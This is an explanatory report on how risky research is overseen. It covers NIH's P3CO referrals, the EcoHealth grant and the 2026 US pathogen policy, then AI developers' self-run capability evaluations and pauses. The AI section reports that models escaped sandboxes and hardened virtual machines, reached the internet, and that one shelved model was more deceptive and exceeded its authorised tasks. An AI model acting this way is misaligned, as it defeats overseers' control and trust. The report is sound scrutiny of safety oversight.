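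For research in NIH's own laboratories, a panel of officials from several NIH offices and institutes, not NIAID alone, decided whether to refer a project. NIH did not require this panel to check for ePPP work until it changed its policy in September 2022, during GAO's audit.

The small number of referrals is weaker evidence against NIH than Ebright suggested. He himself estimated that gain-of-function research of concern made up less than 1% of virology. Some researchers may also have dropped the risky part of a proposal after talking to NIAID, in which case P3CO would have prevented an experiment without adding to the number of referrals. The published figures do not show whether the number was low for these reasons or because proposals that should have been referred were not. The departmental group could not check for missed referrals because it had no power to examine proposals that NIAID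 had not referred.

Inglesby and Lipsitch were more concerned about the group's members. They conceded that full independence might not be practical, but wanted most of the experts to work outside the funding agency, its parent department and its sister agencies. A group of HHS officials could not meet that condition, even if none of them worked at NIH.

Some members of Congress wanted a separate board that could overrule the funder, which the P3CO group could not do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025), bills introduced in the Senate and the House would set up such a board to vote on whether an agency could fund high-risk research.

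### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-documented referral decision concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases passing from wildlife to people. In 2014 NIAID gave it a grant for research on bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The grant later became part of the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. NIH told auditors it did not believe that the experiments at issue had any connection with the virus that causes the disease. Whether NIAID should have referred the grant for review is a separate question, which depends on what the experiments could reasonably have been expected to produce.

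The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) describes how NIAID staff read EcoHealth's progress report in May 2016, during the funding pause, and warned that the pause might cover its work. The researchers were combining parts of different coronaviruses into hybrids called chimeras.

EcoHealth replied that the work was highly unlikely to have "any pathogenic potential". It offered to stop experiments with any chimera that grew faster than certain benchmarks, and to tell NIAID. In July NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made this offer a condition of the grant.

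NIAID reviewed the grant again after P3CO took effect and decided in July 2018 that the new policy did not cover the chimera experiments either, so the departmental group never reviewed them. But NIAID tightened the wording of the safeguard, requiring EcoHealth to notify it immediately if a virus's growth exceeded the natural strain's by more than one log (a factor of ten). Further work on that virus might then need departmental review.

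NIH officials gave GAO two reasons for not referring the grant. Nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect humans, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people. The first reason concerns the viruses the researchers started with, but the framework's definition depends on the viruses the experiments would produce. The second addresses the right question, but it is a prediction, and officials also told GAO that there was little data on these viruses. That lack of data was why they had chosen viral growth as a warning sign.

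Work published in 2013 had already shown that a coronavirus from horseshoe bats could infect human cells. Spreading between people requires much more than that, and NIH's prediction may have been sound. But the uncertainty was a reason to seek a second opinion, especially for an institute that told its staff to err on the side of inclusion.

The safeguard then did not work as intended. EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019. HHS rules required NIH to ask about a late report within 30 days, but NIH did not ask until July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted the report that August. NIH concluded from the report that an experiment in Wuhan had passed the tenfold limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately.

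EcoHealth disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth. It also said it had described the same experiment in the previous year's report, which it considered sufficient notice. The inspector general agreed with NIH that a yearly report is not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how or when EcoHealth should give notice. NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks so that it could examine the experiments itself. EcoHealth passed the request to the Wuhan institute, which did not provide the notebooks.

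Even with prompt reporting, the safeguard would have been a poor substitute for referral. It relied on the grant holder to report a result that could halt its own research. It also applied only after researchers had made the virus and measured its growth, whereas P3CO review was supposed to take place before the government funded such work.

NIAID made two more awards to EcoHealth in 2020 and referred neither for P3CO review. For one, a study of emerging viruses in Southeast Asia, staff noticed a possible ePPP on 30 April and asked for details the next day. By 7 May they had decided that the policy did not apply, without taking the proposal to NIAID's own review committee. They added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and report if the experiments had certain outcomes. For the other, a study of the Nipah virus in Bangladesh, NIAID told the auditors that it had found the work outside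 the policy's scope, but gave them no further documents showing that it had considered a referral.

The inspector general's auditors did not assess whether any of these decisions was scientifically correct, because they considered that beyond their expertise. But they recommended that NIH check whether NIAID staff were following the instruction to err on the side of inclusion. Ebright told senators that NIH should have flagged the bat coronavirus grant under both the pause and P3CO. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly told a House committee that neither policy covered it. The departmental group existed to give opinions on such cases, but NIAID never asked it about this grant.

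### What remained unpublished in 2026

GAO reported again in January 2026, this time on how HHS agencies reviewed the risks of all pathogen research and what they told the public. It credited ASPR for describing the four P3CO projects online, but found that agencies still did not regularly publish the outcomes of their risk reviews, the steps they took to reduce risks, or the total number of higher-risk projects they supported.

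The agencies had already gathered much of this information. In December 2024 they sent the president's homeland security adviser a report on projects whose results could be misused, including the risks identified and measures to reduce them. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by the government's policies on such research. Most of these would not have involved an ePPP, but the figure roughly indicates how much work NIH had to screen.

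Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to. Officials at ASPR and CDC suggested releasing totals, including the number of proposals agencies had rejected because of risk. These totals would avoid the main objections officials had raised in 2023 because they would not reveal researchers' ideas or reviewers' names.

As of December 2025, HHS had not carried out GAO's earlier recommendations to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the review group. The new audit did not reassess the group's independence or expertise, or check whether agencies followed their own procedures. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's call for more openness. It replied that the government had suspended all "dangerous gain-of-function research" under an executive order of May 2025, and that it would ensure transparency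 once a replacement policy was in place.

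## The independent review body in the 2026 US policy on pathogen research

The White House issued a successor to P3CO in 2024. It covered gain-of-function experiments and other research that someone might misuse, and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave OSTP, the White House science office, 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research".

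OSTP missed the deadline by more than ten months, and for a time it was unclear whether the older rules still applied. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and came out eight days later. It replaces the 2024 policy and the 2017 guidance behind P3CO. It bans some experiments and sends doubtful ones to a single new panel, the Independent Third-Party Review Body, which serves every federal agency that funds life sciences.

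### Banned research and research that needs review

The policy is concerned with seven outcomes of an experiment:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
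- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The policy bars federal funding for research that aims at one of these outcomes, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if the research could also seriously harm society. Its examples of such harm include heavy agricultural losses and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

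Research that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may receive funding after the new body has reviewed it. Under the policy, an experiment has this potential if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. This partly supplies the standard that GAO wanted for P3CO's phrase "reasonably anticipated". An experiment with a one-in-ten chance of producing a pandemic virus, which P3CO's wording arguably let through, would now almost certainly need review. But the policy does not quantify "substantial", so it is hard to say at what point an experiment is banned rather than reviewed.

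The P3CO group could approve the creation of a dangerous virus if the benefits justified it, whereas the new body has to make sure that a doubtful project does not fall under the ban, if necessary by changing the experiments. Under a footnote, reviewers should still weigh a project's contribution to vaccines or drugs against its possible harm.

### What researchers and their institutions decide

Suppose a microbiologist wants to grow a bacterium in low doses of an antibiotic to see how resistance develops. Before applying for a grant, she must decide whether the work falls under either definition and attest to her answer in writing. An official at her university certifies that the application is truthful.

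If the microbiologist thinks the work may qualify, she and a university committee write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, none of whom may have a conflict of interest with the project. The university can choose to include local residents. If the funding agency is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, which go to the review body.

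The body should finish its review within 90 days where practicable. Its main evidence is a document written by the applicant and their employer, but it can ask for more information, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies can contribute what they know. The policy does not direct it to commission its own risk assessment or visit the laboratory.

After its review, the body makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance, reads the policy this way. One line is less clear. It allows funding for such research "following review and recommendation" by the body, which might mean the recommendation must be favourable. No other passage requires an agency to follow a recommendation against funding.

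The university committee checks ongoing work at least once a year. A researcher whose experiment may have gone beyond what the policy allows must stop it at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit should prevent disputes like the one between EcoHealth and NIH over what "immediately" meant, but the agency still relies on researchers to report themselves.

### Auditing the declarations that no review is needed

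The new policy keeps the funding agency's role in referral, which was P3CO's weakest point, but adds a check on it. Agencies must look for projects that researchers have wrongly declared to be outside the rules. The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of declarations each year.

A random audit could show whether a low number of referrals, like P3CO's, means that few proposals qualify or that reviewers missed many that do. If the body found almost no mistakes in its sample, the low number would be reassuring.

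The audit is better at exposing a pattern of mistakes than at stopping one dangerous experiment. Suppose that ten proposals a year carry a wrong declaration and that the body audits the full 25%. Any one of the ten has a 75% chance of escaping the audit, but the chance that all ten escape is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6%.

If the auditors recognise only half of the wrong declarations they examine, the chance of missing all ten rises to 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. If they recognise every wrong declaration they examine but audit only 2% of declarations, the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

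The last case may be the most realistic. The 25% is a ceiling, and the policy sets no minimum, so a body that audited nothing would still comply. Every application for federal life sciences money will carry a declaration, even if the work has nothing to do with pathogens, and the body also has to complete its reviews in 90 days. It is also unclear which declarations the body will receive. Under one passage, agencies must send it those on "potential DGOF research" (the policy's abbreviation for dangerous gain-of-function) and on certain foreign projects. Read strictly, that excludes the ordinary proposals, where a missed case would be, although the audit clause refers to all negative declarations.

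An auditor here has to compare two predictions about an experiment that has not been done, whereas the engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions. Clear evasions should be easy to spot if the auditor can read the full proposal. Where two competent virologists would disagree, the audit can show that a second opinion was needed, but not that the first was wrong.

Penalties give researchers a reason to be careful even if an audit is unlikely. Researchers can lose their current federal funding, and eligibility for more for up to five years, if they deliberately make a false declaration or if they fail to recognise and report banned research that arises unexpectedly. Because the second rule covers honest mistakes, cautious universities may send the body many harmless projects, leaving it less time for audits.

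### How independent the body would be

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of the *Science* news report that quoted the remark. In his official statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya promised "independent, top-down assessments" of projects that might make biological agents more harmful.

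The panel is more independent than P3CO in at least one respect, because a body serving the whole government is further from NIAID than a group of officials inside NIAID's parent department. But the funding agencies establish it, and the policy does not specify who appoints the members, who pays them or which office will house them. Members may be government officials, and nothing bars officials from the agencies whose grants they review. Inglesby and Lipsitch had wanted a panel made up mostly of outsiders.

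Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant in San Francisco, also asked what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table" in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). P3CO's record shows the gap fairly well. The question of who chooses the members remains open, and evidence from audits of factories and town budgets suggests that it matters a good deal.

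The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Naming them is a change from P3CO's secrecy, though it may expose them to threats. The policy does not define a conflict of interest, so on a narrow reading, a virologist with no stake in the proposal under review would have none, even if stricter rules would damage her own research.

The review body must include microbiologists, physicians and specialists in ethics, cybersecurity, law enforcement and national security, among other fields. Such a group is less likely than a panel of virologists to share one set of assumptions. The body will publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out security matters, business secrets and personal details. An agency that overruled the body might then have to defend the decision in public, but possibly not until months after it had released the funding.

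### Whether the body exists

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the body. Counted from the date on the document, the deadline was 18 October 2026. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's release, which gives 26 October, the date *Science* reported. As of early December, no one appears to have publicly announced that the body exists or who its members are. It may have started work without an announcement, but *Science* had reported that the membership would be public.

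Agencies also had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the suspended projects as paused until NIH had set its own requirements. Under the policy, the suspension lasts until both the guidance and the review arrangements are in place, so a delay in either holds up research, as delay did during the pause of 2014 to 2017.

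### The dispute over the definitions

Scientists have objected more to the scope of the rules than to the review body. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that the policy "broadly defines" categories of research and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease.

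Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, was also uneasy. He told *Science* that the ways agencies could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (reproduced in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the policy an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. She pointed out that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it.

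NIH's actions since the executive order give these worries some support. It suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, and others studied antibodies without using pathogens directly. NIH made those decisions before the new policy existed, but *Science* found that the policy largely keeps the order's wording. The requirement of serious harm to society should exclude most such work, but whether it does will depend on the agencies' guidance and the body's first few decisions.

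The government argues that the old rules were too narrow and too easy to avoid. ASPR says the new policy turns several complex and subjective policies into one clear standard. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in an HHS statement that it replaced "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". The department says that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests can continue.

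The definitions are not very clear, but the EcoHealth grant is a good argument for making them broad. The new policy covers any microbe that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things, so NIH could no longer exclude bat viruses on the grounds that nobody had shown they could infect people. The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which according to *Science* include China, so the work in Wuhan would have been ineligible whatever the experiments involved.

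Privately funded research remains largely outside the ban. Institutions that take federal money must report privately funded work that might qualify as dangerous to their main funding agency each year. Those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. Purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern or someone plans to make the agent.

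### The board proposed in Congress

Congress has considered a stronger design. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, whose vote would determine whether an agency could fund high-risk research. An agency could not overrule this board, whereas it could still award a grant if it disagreed with the 2026 review body.

A statutory board would probably also last longer than the 2026 body, which rests on a White House policy that OSTP must review at least every four years and can rewrite. A president can also stop such a policy quickly, as the executive order of May 2025 did when it halted the 2024 rules a day before they were due to start. Only Congress could abolish a statutory board, although a hostile administration might leave its seats empty or understaff it.

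A binding vote would make the board's mistakes more harmful, whether it wrongly approved a project or wrongly refused one. If it wrongly refused a project during an outbreak, the funding agency could not reverse the decision. Under the 2026 policy, agency heads can request a review within 30 days in an emergency, and they make the final decision. The board would also need a reliable way to learn about projects that researchers had failed to declare, because it could not veto a proposal it never received.

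Senator Rand Paul reported the bill to the full Senate without amendment on 17 September 2025, ten months before the White House issued its own policy.

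## How AI developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities

Under the 2026 pathogen policy, a separate body may audit a virologist's declaration that an experiment is harmless. AI developers make similar declarations about their models, relying mostly on tests that their own staff choose, run and interpret. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, such as through a biological attack, or cause it by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations for the 1 September 2026 release in-house.

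A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. The system card for Fable and Mythos is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in biology and computer security, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly.

### From threshold to release

Before testing a model, the developer has to decide what would count as dangerous. It does so in a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds and the response to each. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer says it will need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI uses two thresholds in each field it tracks. A model at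 the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one at the Critical level could create new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

Each company writes its own framework and can revise it. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for novel biological and chemical weapons and one for automated AI research. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds, since they wrote the first ones for models that did not yet exist. But when a threshold changes just as models come close to it, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company fixed a mistake or relaxed its standard. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, also put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds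 and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, part of a set of online notes on an earlier system card.

Staff next choose the tests and the version of the model to run them on. Training produces a series of snapshots, and Anthropic evaluates several of them. If it thinks a model does not advance the frontier, it may skip the most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. This saves effort when the tests are unlikely to find anything new, but it also means the company can judge a model unremarkable before running the tests best able to show otherwise.

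A test shows only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, an effort developers call elicitation. Most released models refuse questions about weapons, so a low score may reflect refusal more than ignorance. Anthropic therefore did much of its biology testing on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Even this version occasionally refused or did badly on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic believed this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so a company that wants to release the model has little commercial reason to improve its elicitation.

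Executives then decide whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can override. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which recommends removing that power. Leadership does not always have the last word, because in 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns.

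Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, approved releases and informed the board before going ahead. Anthropic has since changed how it governs and reviews its risk reports. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Safety staff at these companies can object to a release, but the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

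The company also chooses what to publish. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google described tests as informative in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro but withheld the results. He also found several such cases in Anthropic's 150-page card for Claude Opus 4.5.

### The biology threshold and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to complete the whole process of developing novel weapons, in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. The scarcity of such specialists is now the main obstacle to developing these weapons.

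Three automated tests bore on CB-1. For each, Anthropic had defined a result that it would regard as notable.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Getting past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens by at least one method | All five criteria met for one pathogen |

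The model scored more than twice as high as the experts on the image questions. Anthropic still concluded only that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, and wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident either way. The company treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold and applied the matching protections, which include automated filters on conversations and security against theft of the model.

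Here the company was in doubt and chose the option that went against its commercial interest, since filters annoy paying customers. But it can loosen the filters later. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company made the earlier Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted fewer false alarms, and it kept its restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology. A threshold decision therefore doesn't settle how strict the resulting safeguards will be, because the company decides that too.

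Anthropic acknowledged that the automatic grader in the third test may reject some approaches that would work and pass some that would not, and the company plans to stop using it. Once a model passes the other two tests, they can no longer distinguish it from a far more dangerous one.

The CB-2 decision relied more on people. Specialists in chemical and biological defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. No expert has given any model a 4. Chemists who disagree this much about one model are unlikely to detect a modest difference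 between two models. Adding more chemists would help only if they applied the scale in the same way.

A second exercise used a defensive task, so that participants could work on a hard biological problem without designing a weapon. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had an expert in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

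On its own, this result points towards CB-2, since generalists with the model nearly matched people with the relevant training. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with it, agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in this scenario. But the expert teams did not consist of the few world-leading specialists the threshold mentions, so the result does not show that the model can replace expertise that scarce. A written plan also leaves out most of the work of making anything.

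Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It gave four reasons: the model was weak at generating novel ideas, had poor strategic judgement, misjudged how reliable its technical claims were, and made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch. The last reason is the most persuasive, because a team would still need a specialist to find the model's errors. Testers described overoptimistic plans and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model often caught such errors, while others carried them forward.

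None of these reasons is a measurement, and no published rule connects them to the threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether a model with better ideas but the same mistakes would cross it, or how many experts would have to award a 4. Anthropic wrote, with some uncertainty, that the weaknesses kept the model below CB-2 "in our estimation". In June it had said that the same judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Partly because of that uncertainty, it restricted advanced biology research on Fable 5.1 as it had on Fable 5, although neither model had officially crossed the threshold.

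The card is also slightly inconsistent about which version of the model was tested. The introduction to its summary of findings says Anthropic ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but the biology chapter says several scores came from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic considered that snapshot representative, so the difference may not matter, but outsiders can't rerun the tests to find out.

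### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2, mainly by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the biology tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had counted against CB-2. Anthropic had used the same method for Claude Opus 5, judging that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5.

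Comparison is a sensible shortcut when two models are close. But a chain of comparisons can lead a long way from where it began. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new model is 10% better than the last on some measure of biological skill. No single step would look like a leap, but after seven releases the newest model would be

1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

times as good as the first. A fixed threshold would catch this drift. "Only modestly better than the last one" would not.

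Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic again decided against CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, this time with people using the model on two scenarios. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the two exercises were similar enough to compare, that is a rise of nearly 80% in seven weeks. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

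Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but complained that Anthropic had not explained how much higher the number would have had to be to change it. He expects that a model will eventually bring a step change, or that someone will find a way around the weaknesses that now limit the models, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

A leap in the model itself and a better way of using an existing model call for different remedies. Testers could in principle detect a leap before release, if their tests were hard enough to measure it. A better way of using the model might appear months after release, when the card is already out of date. The Mythos 5.2 exercise is a small example of this problem. Teams reported significant operational trouble that may have come from the products and tools around the model rather than from its abilities. People with smoother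 tools might have got more out of the same model.

As long as the steps between models stay small, frequent releases can make leaps in ability less likely to be missed, because each new model can be compared with a recent, well-tested one. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in spring 2026, was a larger jump than most previous releases, according to *Section 1* of the online notes on its card. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale as one limit of its analysis of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

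Several models in a row that fall just short of the CB-2 threshold may look as suspicious as Gujarat's pollution readings just below the legal limit, but honest tests of gradually improving models would produce the same pattern. Repeating the tests could show which explanation is right, as it did in Gujarat, but that would require a version of the model that does not refuse to answer, which only Anthropic can supply.

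Numerical thresholds would help, and the Future of Life Institute recommends them. But a dispute over another of Anthropic's thresholds suggests that people would still disagree about whether a model had crossed them. To decide whether AI has dramatically accelerated its own research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI. Mowshowitz points to an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the acceleration inside Anthropic was about 1.9-fold and could be as high as threefold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed, but because the threshold was numerical, outsiders could at least see how close the decision was.

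Earlier in the year, Mowshowitz had warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to produce reliable results for the next generation of models. By November he thought most of its decisions were still good, although he described them as "a function of vibes". An outsider can believe that Anthropic has been right so far and also that its tests would not reveal a mistake.

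### Shelved models, pauses and a dropped promise

OpenAI acted on bad results from its own tests at least twice between August and October 2026, which suggests that developers' tests are not only for show.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing its most advanced work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, and that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company's highest. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about three and a half weeks after the announcement. It may have concluded that Astra did not meet the threshold or that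 its safeguards were strong enough, but in either case it was judging its own product.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Before resuming, the company strengthened the barriers around its training systems and had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that engineers had meant to isolate. Outside testers would probably not have found these faults, because they do not usually have access to a developer's training systems.

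During the second pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Giving up a planned product is stronger evidence of sincerity than a published promise, though the loss was limited because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A deceptive agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve it. Safety and commercial interest would conflict more sharply over a model that followed instructions perfectly,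 including a request for help with a weapon.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. Nobody else can test a model that OpenAI never released, and the public knows about its faults only through the company and journalists. Staff could contradict a false claim about a pause, and companies that supply computing power might notice a drop in use, but neither has a duty to tell the public. OpenAI's motive for slowing down is also uncertain. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training could free some computing power for customers, but there is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

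A few known cases of restraint also cannot show how often executives see a worrying result, decide it was a fluke and release the model anyway. The public hears about a bad result when the company acts on it or someone leaks it, so such a release might leave no public trace.

Anthropic also limited access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking, although the company's own policy did not require this. The decision shows that a company may be more careful than its policy requires. But because this restraint was voluntary, executives may later do only the minimum.

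Anthropic had already weakened its framework by then. Earlier versions committed it to pausing training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made such pledges conditional on competitors' actions. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

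The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead and the world is no safer. That may well be true, but it was equally true when Anthropic made the promise. The promise was valuable because it would be hard to keep, and a commitment that a company can withdraw when it starts to matter gives the public little assurance. Because both versions of the framework were published, anyone could compare them and see the retreat, which made this the easiest event in this section for outsiders to verify.

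By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. OpenAI went further than this position required when it paused twice on its own. According to Siddiqui, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was considering a coordinated pause with rivals. Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier" around the same time, and its next release was Opus 5.5.

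OpenAI has also started work on stricter internal requirements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star". Writing out the full argument makes it easier for critics to find hidden assumptions, but only if they are allowed to read it.

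### How the Future of Life Institute graded the developers

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It gathered evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven specialists in AI research and governance then graded each company in each area. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. The final grades are averages of the specialists' scores.

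Risk assessment is the area closest to this section's subject. Three of its six indicators cover the company's own dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation and trials with human participants. The other three cover independent review of those evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
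| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

OpenAI narrowly led on risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and used more varied outside testers. The reviewers praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and misalignment, including its strong elicitation. They found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so a bad result would not have obliged the company to act.

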